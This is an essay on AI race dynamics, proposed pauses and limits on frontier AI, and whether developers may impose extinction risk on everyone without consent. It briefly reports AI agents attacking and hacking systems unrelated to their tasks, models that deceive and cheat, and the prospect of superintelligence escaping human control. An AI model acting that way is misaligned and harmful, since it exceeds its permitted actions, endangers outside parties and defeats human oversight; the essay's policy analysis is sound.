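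In the LessWrong comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley used hypothetical numbers to argue against one company stopping alone. If Anthropic believes things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when it builds superintelligence quickly, but only a 60 per cent chance when another company does, then stopping alone looks like a bad bet.

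The 20-point difference overstates what Anthropic gains by staying in the race, because it might not win. If it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, staying in raises the chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 per cent. Another strong competitor may also make every company hurry. If Anthropic's presence lowers every company's chance of a good outcome by more than about seven percentage points, it would do better to stop. The argument for staying in depends on the size of this effect, which nobody has measured.

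### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects the risks developers take. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so a team can improve its chances by becoming more capable or by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

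Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But with n equal teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost:

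s = μ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least en, no team gains by cutting corners, so every team chooses complete safety.

The model has different solutions for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
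|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every row, less enmity makes the race safer and more teams make it more dangerous. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than recklessness and teams know only their own capability. If μ is 6 and e is 0.5, the risk is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

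Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when they need to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the level of enmity. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. With the same lead and half the enmity, the risk falls to 40 per cent.

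AI companies already learn a good deal about one another from benchmarks and published loss curves, and in the model this knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But companies also need it to check whether others are keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can make trust harder.

The model also shows why an agreement is attractive but unstable. Two teams with maximum enmity, no knowledge of capabilities and μ = 1 can each expect a result worth 0.25 if they race and 0.5 if both choose complete safety. If one team cheats while the other keeps the agreement, the cheater does best by cutting its safety to about 0.82. That raises its own result only to 0.54 but lowers the other team's to 0.33. The gain from cheating is small enough that a fairly modest penalty could remove the temptation. Without a penalty, each team has a reason to respond to the other's safety cuts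 with its own until both are back at 0.25.

The teams in this model know exactly how dangerous each shortcut is, but real developers disagree about this, and one that thinks the risk is tiny may cut corners even if it doesn't dislike its rivals. The model also treats safety only as a handicap, whereas Amodei thinks it can help a company compete. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have the same effect.

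Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic makes other companies race to superintelligence as well as to better practices. That is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. The events of 2026 suggest that good examples have not been enough. Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's AI models began hacking outside systems. The report does not establish that competition was the reason, but the model of competition predicts this behaviour.

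### How close is China?

According to the passage of Amodei's second essay that StanislavKrym quotes, the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. Scher and colleagues similarly estimated in 2025 that the United States could pause alone for around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

The American lead over China has been larger in computing power than in models. In spring 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had counted, and China about 15 per cent. If effective computing power triples every year, as in the earlier example of a pause, this fivefold advantage amounts to a lead of about a year and a half.

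Several things could explain the difference. A country's total does not show how much one company can spend on one model. Chinese developers can also learn from published research, improve their own algorithms, or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. RogerDearnaley suspects that American companies have recently made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result, but he offers no figures.

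These estimates support the claim that a rival is close, but for most American companies the closest rival is another American company. The US government can make both slow down at once. A law that binds every American developer would therefore not make any of them fall behind the others, and China could overtake them only if the delay were longer than the US lead.

How much the United States could reduce the risk by using its lead of 6 to 12 months for safety work depends on how fast safety research advances. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, using the entire lead would reduce it only to 18 or 19 per cent. If the risk halves every year, it would fall to between 10 and 14 per cent. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that he thinks making the risk very small would take many years,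 far more than the American lead. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would reduce it greatly. Even that is more than the lead he describes, so his plan also needs China to slow down or fall further behind.

Export controls on chips could widen the United States' lead over China. Amodei supports three bills for this purpose, and Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. In the race model, a longer lead makes the leader safer if the leader uses it to work on safety. But if China sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back permanently, enmity between the two countries will rise and offset some of the gain in safety.

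It is much harder to know whether China would slow down in return. A superintelligence that escaped human control would threaten the Chinese government as much as any other, so it has a reason to agree to limits. Amodei welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would not limit AI development. Lifland wants the United States to find out whether China would slow down by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show that it is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Testing China's intentions this way would use up part of the American lead.

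### Amodei's waiting period

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two developments convinced him to call for slower AI progress. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He worries that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

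He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a dangerous one might behave. Research on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack other systems, so researchers can learn much more from them.

In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law to make companies use the time. They would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could stop a company from training, using or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

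The law would also require a company to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. This is intended to prevent what Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without any human understanding of the process. Researchers could continue their work with older models during the wait, and people would have time to examine the new one.

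Amodei wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new law, but he does not think liability alone would keep people safe.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a weaker version of the proposed waiting period, and the company calls it an experiment. The six-week postponement of its next model is a separate measure.

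### OpenAI's evolving limits

On the day Amodei's essay made the news, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

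The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests perplexity as the common measure. It wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and says its training pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

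Constantin points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes considers the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes, *People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). That is fair so far, because a limit that can always move restrains nobody until someone other than the developer decides when it moves. Monitoring is still a sensible basis for the first limit, because people can test whether they can follow what a model is doing, whereas they cannot infer what a model can do from its perplexity.

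### The White House Accord

Under the accord that six companies signed in September, each should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team and then an external auditor should check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee everyone involved. The signatories may eventually support turning these measures into law, but the accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

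The companies agreed on dates in December. By the end of 2026, each must have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. Each company will also "aim to" have its board committee meet by then, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

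The accord doesn't limit capability or speed, so a company could pass every audit while advancing as fast as it liked. But if the companies later agree to such limits, auditors who already know their systems could verify compliance much sooner than a new agency could.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes furthest. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 computing operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Many existing models exceed the ban's threshold, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 operations.

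A limit on computing power becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If better algorithms double what developers can do with a given amount of computing power every year, a legal training run in five years would achieve as much as a run with 32 times the computing power today. The treaty would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, and inspectors would enforce this ban through interviews and reports from whistleblowers.

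To enforce the limit on training, the coalition would find existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Intelligence agencies would check supply-chain records and electricity use for signs of hidden chips, and inspectors could demand access to suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues argue that this is practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

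Breaking the proposed limit takes far fewer chips, however. One Nvidia B200 chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at realistic efficiency, so a hundred of them could reach 10^24 operations in less than two months. A model trained with that much computation would be well behind the frontier today. One hidden cluster might therefore not matter much, but it would become more dangerous if secret research on algorithms continued.

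A country that refused to join the coalition could face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, the coalition would "disrupt" that country's development of superintelligence. This threat is a response to the objection that a single defector could defeat the agreement, but carrying it out against a nuclear-armed state could start a war.

| Proposal | What triggers a limit | Who checks | Who enforces | What happens to a defector |
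|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | A new model that advances the frontier | Outside evaluators inside the company | Anthropic | Loss of reputation |
| Amodei's proposed law | A significantly more capable model | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The US government | The government can block the model, and victims can sue |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Successive capability thresholds | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
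| White House Accord | None | Internal team, external auditor and board committee | The companies | Not stated |
| Draft treaty | Training above 10^22 or 10^24 operations; banned research | A technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Sanctions, then disruption of its AI projects |

Only the proposed law and the treaty would let anyone force an unwilling developer to stop. The law would not reach beyond the United States. The treaty would, but the treaty proposal acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

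### Is two weeks worth anything?

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is almost at a loss for words at how short Anthropic's 14-day wait is. He supposes that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Even if all progress stopped during the wait for each generation, the world would gain only 6 × 14 = 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, but he now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50.

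Lifland's computer model suggests that even 84 days is too generous. If Anthropic's wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. These are all median estimates, and those for the longer wait are highly uncertain.

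A short delay can still be worthwhile. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth for each year of delay. Four extra weeks would reduce it by about 0.16 percentage points, equivalent to about 13 million lives. About 5 million people die every four weeks at today's rate, so the delay would be worthwhile even if superintelligence could have saved all of them. But 99 per cent of the risk would remain. Lifland calls the 14 days "non-negligible" and also values the practice it gives companies.

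Häggström's main objection is that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do too. Häggström believes anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay this. Scott Alexander has argued against stopping unilaterally, while Mowshowitz and Buterin have published replies in favour of it.

Häggström's principle is hard to dispute if stopping would delay the catastrophe. By RogerDearnaley's numbers, stopping might only change who causes it. But that possibility is a weak excuse for rejecting a longer wait, because a company can wait 60 days without leaving the race. Anthropic could also offer to extend its wait whenever a competitor matched it, and would lose little if nobody accepted.

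### Would limits help China or the leading companies?

Small limits would not give China the lead. Lifland estimates that a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of most white-collar work by no more than five months. If the United States is 6 to 12 months ahead, it would still be ahead after that delay, though perhaps only barely. Chinese developers who learn from American models might also slow down. The risk of losing the lead is much greater with a national halt lasting years, which is why Scher and colleagues want China to take part from the beginning. They add that an agreement between only the United States and China would fail within a couple of years, when the next country caught up.

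Other critics suspect that the leading companies want limits to protect themselves. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. A blogger answered in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) that it would be "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars in revenue if its competitors stopped developing. Scientific American reports that, to sceptics, Anthropic's warnings can look like a business strategy that draws regulators' attention to the frontier while the company keeps racing towards it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

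Whether limits protect the leaders depends on how the limits are designed. A waiting period that applies only to models ahead of the frontier disadvantages the leader most. If the leader is three months ahead and has to wait two, its rivals can catch up while using their own models freely. Compulsory audits and evaluators favour large companies, because a small one has to pay for them out of much less revenue.

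The draft treaty would protect existing AI companies most. People could keep using today's AI, but a newcomer could not legally train a model as large as those already on sale. Existing companies would keep their customers and no longer need to spend billions on the next generation of models. Governments could tax the resulting profits or make the companies license their models to others, but without such measures, the suspicion that the treaty serves existing companies would be justified.

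Besides the lost benefits and the risk of authoritarian rule, Scher and colleagues list three other drawbacks of their proposal. It would end the American lead in AI, expose sensitive information to inspectors, and cause losses in industry and financial markets. They think the risk of authoritarianism would still be lower than on the present course, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the agreement.

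That 10 per cent risk is too low to justify a very long halt if only people alive today count and all they want is to reach a safe superintelligence. About a quarter of them would die during a 20-year halt, assuming mortality starts at 0.8 per cent a year and rises as they age, so the halt would have to remove a risk of about 24 per cent. Scher and colleagues believe the risk is far higher than that. Someone who accepts only the 10 per cent could justify a very long halt by giving weight to future generations, or by valuing the years that people live before superintelligence arrives.

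## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf

Even if launching superintelligence were a good bet for the average person, a few developers might have no right to make that bet for everyone. People who disagree about this often picture the launch differently, some as Russian roulette and others as risky surgery.

### Roulette and surgery

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the philosopher Tam Hunt made the roulette comparison in the magazine Nautilus in August 2023. They argued that nobody can control a system far more intelligent than its makers, because predicting its actions would require equal intelligence. In their view, developers who tried to make AI safer would still be playing Russian roulette with "a live round in almost every chamber".

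Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on AI, blames governments for letting private companies play roulette with every human being. In February 2026 he called this "a total dereliction of duty" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). He believes that the heads of the main AI companies would like to stop racing, but that investors would remove any who stopped alone.

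In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean risk estimate was 16.2 per cent, close to the roughly 17 per cent chance of dying in Russian roulette with one round in six chambers. The median estimate of 5 per cent would correspond to a revolver with 20 chambers. The comparison is partly apt because developers impose the risk on people who never agreed to it. But refusing to play roulette keeps a person safe, whereas everyone alive today will die of something if medicine does not improve.

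For that reason Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. But that patient has only months to live without the operation, while in Bostrom's own model the average person has 40 years left. A closer comparison would be a healthy 30-year-old offered an operation that might prevent old age or might kill them immediately. Such a person could want the operation and still have good reason to wait for better surgeons.

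Patients consent to surgery, and surgeons may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if they are sure the operation would prolong the patient's life. Developers who launched a superintelligence would in effect operate on eight billion people without asking most of them.

Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent in an emergency because the patient cannot answer and may die before waking. A defender of an early launch could say that humanity is in a similar position because it has no single voice, but most people can answer for themselves. About 0.8 per cent of them would die during a year spent asking, which is a heavy loss but far from the near-certain death that justifies the doctor's decision.

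### When may people put others at risk?

Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers think people have a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed. It is hard to say how far the right against risk extends. Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a probability of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates someone's rights. If any probability above zero violates them, nobody may drive a car through a town.

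A veto for everyone would have the same effect. If eight billion people could each block a launch and only one in a billion wanted to, the chance of at least one veto would be above 99.9 per cent. The rule would also block vaccination campaigns, new roads and any moratorium on superintelligence.

Smith solves the problem by separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A careful driver kills someone only if something goes wrong, such as a brake failure, whereas a Russian roulette player can die when the gun works normally. If developers had a well-understood method of alignment, a catastrophe would mean that something had broken. But if they launched merely hoping the system was aligned, a catastrophe would be an ordinary result of the gamble, and the roulette comparison would be fair.

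In his contractualism, T. M. Scanlon tries to judge such cases without adding up gains and losses across people. Under this theory, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, as Endörfer (2025) explains in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. People may object only on their own account, and the strongest individual objection wins. It is wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort because none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

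Contractualists disagree about how to weigh risks of harm. Suppose that parts falling from aircraft give each of ten million people a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of severe injury. Johann Frick and other "ex ante" contractualists discount each person's complaint by how unlikely the injury is, so each complaint is weak and the planes may fly. "Ex post" contractualists count the injury in full if somebody will foreseeably suffer it. About ten people will, so on this view the planes should stay on the ground, although Endörfer thinks that compensating the victims could change that. According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Scanlon originally held the ex post view.

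Neither version clearly forbids a launch with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Each person's risk would be 100,000 times the risk from aircraft parts, so their complaint against launching is serious even after discounting. But a dying person whom superintelligence might save also has a serious complaint against not launching.

Under the ex post view, Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it. Falling aircraft parts meet this test because they hit different people at different times. Launching a superintelligence with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone does not, because there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody will be harmed. Endörfer was writing about routine activities, and contractualists still disagree about how to discount less certain harms. But the test is a poor guide to superintelligence, because it would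 rule out flying while giving no clear grounds to object to a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but he thinks others may expose a person to risk as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each of them also gets to drive. A farmer who will never build an AI system has no such exchange with the people who do, so building superintelligence could meet Hansson's condition only if the farmer received a fair share of the benefits.

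In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk from superintelligence. They argue that fairness entitles her to some of the gains. They also suggest compensating people for the risk itself, since those who die could not be compensated afterward.

Developers could not afford to pay that compensation in advance. Compensating eight billion people for a 1 per cent risk of death would cost $800 trillion, or about seven years of world output, at the value American agencies put on a life. The money would have to come from the gains from superintelligence, which could be large enough. If world output grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of that output would give everyone an income of $40,000 a year.

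A promise to share the proceeds of superintelligence means little if the developer can break it after launch, when nobody may be strong enough to enforce it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, so most people would gain from an agreement to share the proceeds, as they do from insurance. This incentive will weaken as the likely winners become clear. Sharing the proceeds also doesn't replace consent, just as a patient's recovery doesn't justify operating on them against their will.

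### Delay also kills people who did not consent

Supporters of rapid development can argue that a moratorium would also lack everyone's consent. About 170,000 people die every day, and if superintelligence could have saved them, a government that blocked it would be deciding their fate without asking them.

Many people think killing is worse than letting die, but this only partly justifies a moratorium, which goes further than failing to help because it stops others from helping. Holding back a lifeguard is much worse than being unable to swim. Still, it would be right to hold back a lifeguard whose rescue attempt had a one-in-ten chance of drowning everyone on the beach. Dying patients may accept a dangerous experimental drug for themselves, but they may not insist on one that could kill the whole ward. Superintelligence is like the second drug because nobody can opt out of the risk.

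The calculation can count killing a person as worse than preventing that person's rescue without letting this difference decide the answer. Someone who thinks killing is twice as bad would need a cut in extinction risk of 0.4 percentage points, rather than 0.8, to justify a year's delay. But if killing were infinitely worse, even a one-in-a-trillion risk would rule out a launch, however many people died waiting, which few would accept.

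### The old, the sick and the poor

People also differ in how long they would want to wait. If the launch risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the simple rule for ending a wait implies that an 80-year-old with a 6 per cent yearly risk of dying would want a launch once the launch risk was below about 36 per cent. A 40-year-old with a 0.2 per cent yearly risk of dying would wait until the launch risk was below 2 per cent.

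A fixed delay can help the young and hurt the old. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the launch risk from 20 to 7 per cent. A 20-year-old's chance of reaching a safe superintelligence would rise from 80 to about 92 per cent. If only a third of 80-year-olds lived through those ten years, their chance would fall from 80 to 31 per cent.

Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from success. Public policy often gives extra weight to the worst-off, and he argues that doing so here favours an earlier launch. He also notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, and so less time to wait, even though their populations are younger.

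The result depends on what makes someone badly off. Counting the years people have left gives priority to the old and favours speed, while counting the years they have already lived gives priority to the young and favours waiting. Bostrom rejects the second measure, using an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless treated, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely for having lived less. He prefers to compare total lifespans, which in rich countries probably also favours an earlier launch, because today's young people can expect to live longer in total than most of today's old.

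Bostrom compares the lives people would have without superintelligence. But a five-year-old killed by a failed launch would have a shorter life than almost anyone who died waiting. If priority goes instead to the people whose lives actually turn out shortest, avoiding a catastrophe gets extra weight and the argument for speed becomes much weaker.

The argument also assumes that the poor would receive the new treatments promptly, although many of them still do not get existing cures for diseases such as tuberculosis. If rejuvenation reached poor countries 20 years after rich ones, people in poor countries would face the full risk on the day of the launch, and perhaps a quarter of them would die before the treatment arrived.

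The AI developers who would make the decision face the same risk of extinction as everyone else. But as Bostrom acknowledges, a successful launch could also bring them a disproportionate share of the profits and glory. They may therefore accept a higher risk than other people of the same age and health.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who cared only about the common good could launch too readily. Suppose that six of them can each launch a system that is in fact too dangerous, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all six judge correctly is 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent. The chance that at least one launches is therefore 47 per cent. For N developers who each have a probability p of making the mistake, it is

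1 − (1 − p)^N

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody, and that person is probably mistaken. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and had not. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

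Requiring agreement reduces this danger, but giving everyone a veto creates the opposite one. This table assumes that each of the six developers also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous:

| Who must judge the system safe | Chance of launching a dangerous system | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the six | 47% | 0.0001% |
| At least four of the six | 0.1% | 1.6% |
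| All six | 0.0001% | 47% |

A majority vote does well at avoiding both mistaken launches and mistaken refusals. Under a veto, the most pessimistic developer decides, but developers can usually reconsider a mistaken refusal later, whereas they may be unable to reverse a mistaken launch.

These figures depend heavily on the developers making independent mistakes. Real developers use similar methods and read the same research, so a flaw in a popular safety test could mislead all of them. If they always made the same mistake, the chance of launching a dangerous system would be 10 per cent under every voting rule. Evaluators who use different methods could therefore help more than extra voters who rely on the same tests.

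Developers can also correct for the curse without a vote, as the online reply *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues. To keep the combined chance of a mistaken launch at 10 per cent, each of the six would have to lower its own chance of error to about 1.7 per cent. That requires every developer to accept a stricter standard than it would use alone, which is difficult in a race.

If only those able to launch a superintelligence could vote on whether to do so, the voters would be unusually optimistic, because the vote would leave out people who could have built one but decided that it was too dangerous to try. Bostrom and colleagues discuss extending such votes to everyone the decision affects, but do not settle whether to do so.

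Scientists have sometimes managed to decide together how to handle a risk. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its dangers. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced safety guidelines. But unlike AI developers, those scientists did not have investors who had put hundreds of billions of dollars into the research.

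*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online reply, objects that people who ignored the majority have often brought progress. Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most of his peers would presumably have voted against leaking them. They answer that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than the failures. A stronger answer for superintelligence is that society can usually recover from a maverick's mistake, but not from one that ends the world, so the past successes of mavericks don't justify letting anyone take that risk alone.

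### The *Statement on Superintelligence*

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which makes consent an explicit requirement. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until it also has "strong public buy-in".

The signatories come from an unusually wide range of politics and professions, according to the institute's announcement (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. So did the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry and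 Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. About 5,000 of the signatures come from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The Statement does not define either condition. It does not say what share of which scientists would make a consensus, or how low the risk must be to count as safe. A 1 per cent chance of extinction would be far below many researchers' estimates but would still mean 80 million expected deaths. "Public buy-in" could mean a majority in an American poll or a referendum in every country. If about 190 countries had to approve and each had an independent 99 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of unanimous approval would be only 15 per cent. The Statement also does not say who would decide whether the conditions have been met.

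Critics complained about this vagueness at once. The Center for AI Safety newsletter reports that Ball and others said the statement lacked detail on how a moratorium would work and that one would be difficult to carry out. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, recounts the dispute in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025). Ball argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because it would need a global body with enormous power. He said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence, but the safety condition troubled him because he could not see how the prohibition would allow the research needed to meet it.

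Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are much easier to carry out. The comparison supports the Statement as an expression of principle, which is how Mowshowitz and the blogger Scott Alexander defend it. It gives less support to the Statement as a rule, because lawmakers who banned child labour eventually had to choose an age, and a law based on the Statement would need similar thresholds.

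Vague conditions also favour supporters of the prohibition, because it stays in force until somebody shows that both conditions hold, and any disagreement about their meaning prolongs it. One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met such criteria. Most of those technologies could not have killed everyone, which is a good reason to set a higher standard for superintelligence. But the question shows how a prohibition intended to be temporary could become permanent if it has no thresholds.

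### What polls can show about consent

The institute released a poll of American adults alongside the Statement. Hardin reports that 64 per cent wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll also found that 73 per cent supported strong regulation, while only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development.

The poll does not support Tegmark's conclusion that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because the other 95 per cent include undecided people and people who might want fast development with some rules. Hardin gives the percentages but not the exact questions, and small differences in wording can matter. The Center for AI Safety describes the same result as a demand that superintelligence be "proven safe and controllable", which is a stricter standard than scientific agreement. The institute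 was also campaigning for the prohibition, so a poll by an organisation with no position would be more convincing.

The recent surveys suggest that AI researchers and people who work on national security are also uneasy. Their answers are relevant to the Statement's demand for scientific consensus, but specialists cannot consent for the public.

Polls are better at showing that people have not consented than that they have. If 64 per cent of Americans want development to wait, developers cannot plausibly claim that the public has agreed to the risk. But even a 64 per cent majority for an immediate launch could not have consented for the other 36 per cent, or for the roughly 97 per cent of humanity who are not American adults.

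Democracies impose risks on people who voted against them, for example by building power stations. This is acceptable partly because the losing side can campaign to reverse the decision at the next election. Nobody could reverse an extinction, so a narrow majority gives a government much less authority to risk one.

Consent also has to be informed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, recalls hearing colleagues there say things like "We need to sell the public on AGI", because people would otherwise be angry and not let the company build it. If developers won public support mainly through advertising, a poll might show strong support even though people had heard about AGI mainly from companies with a financial interest in building it.
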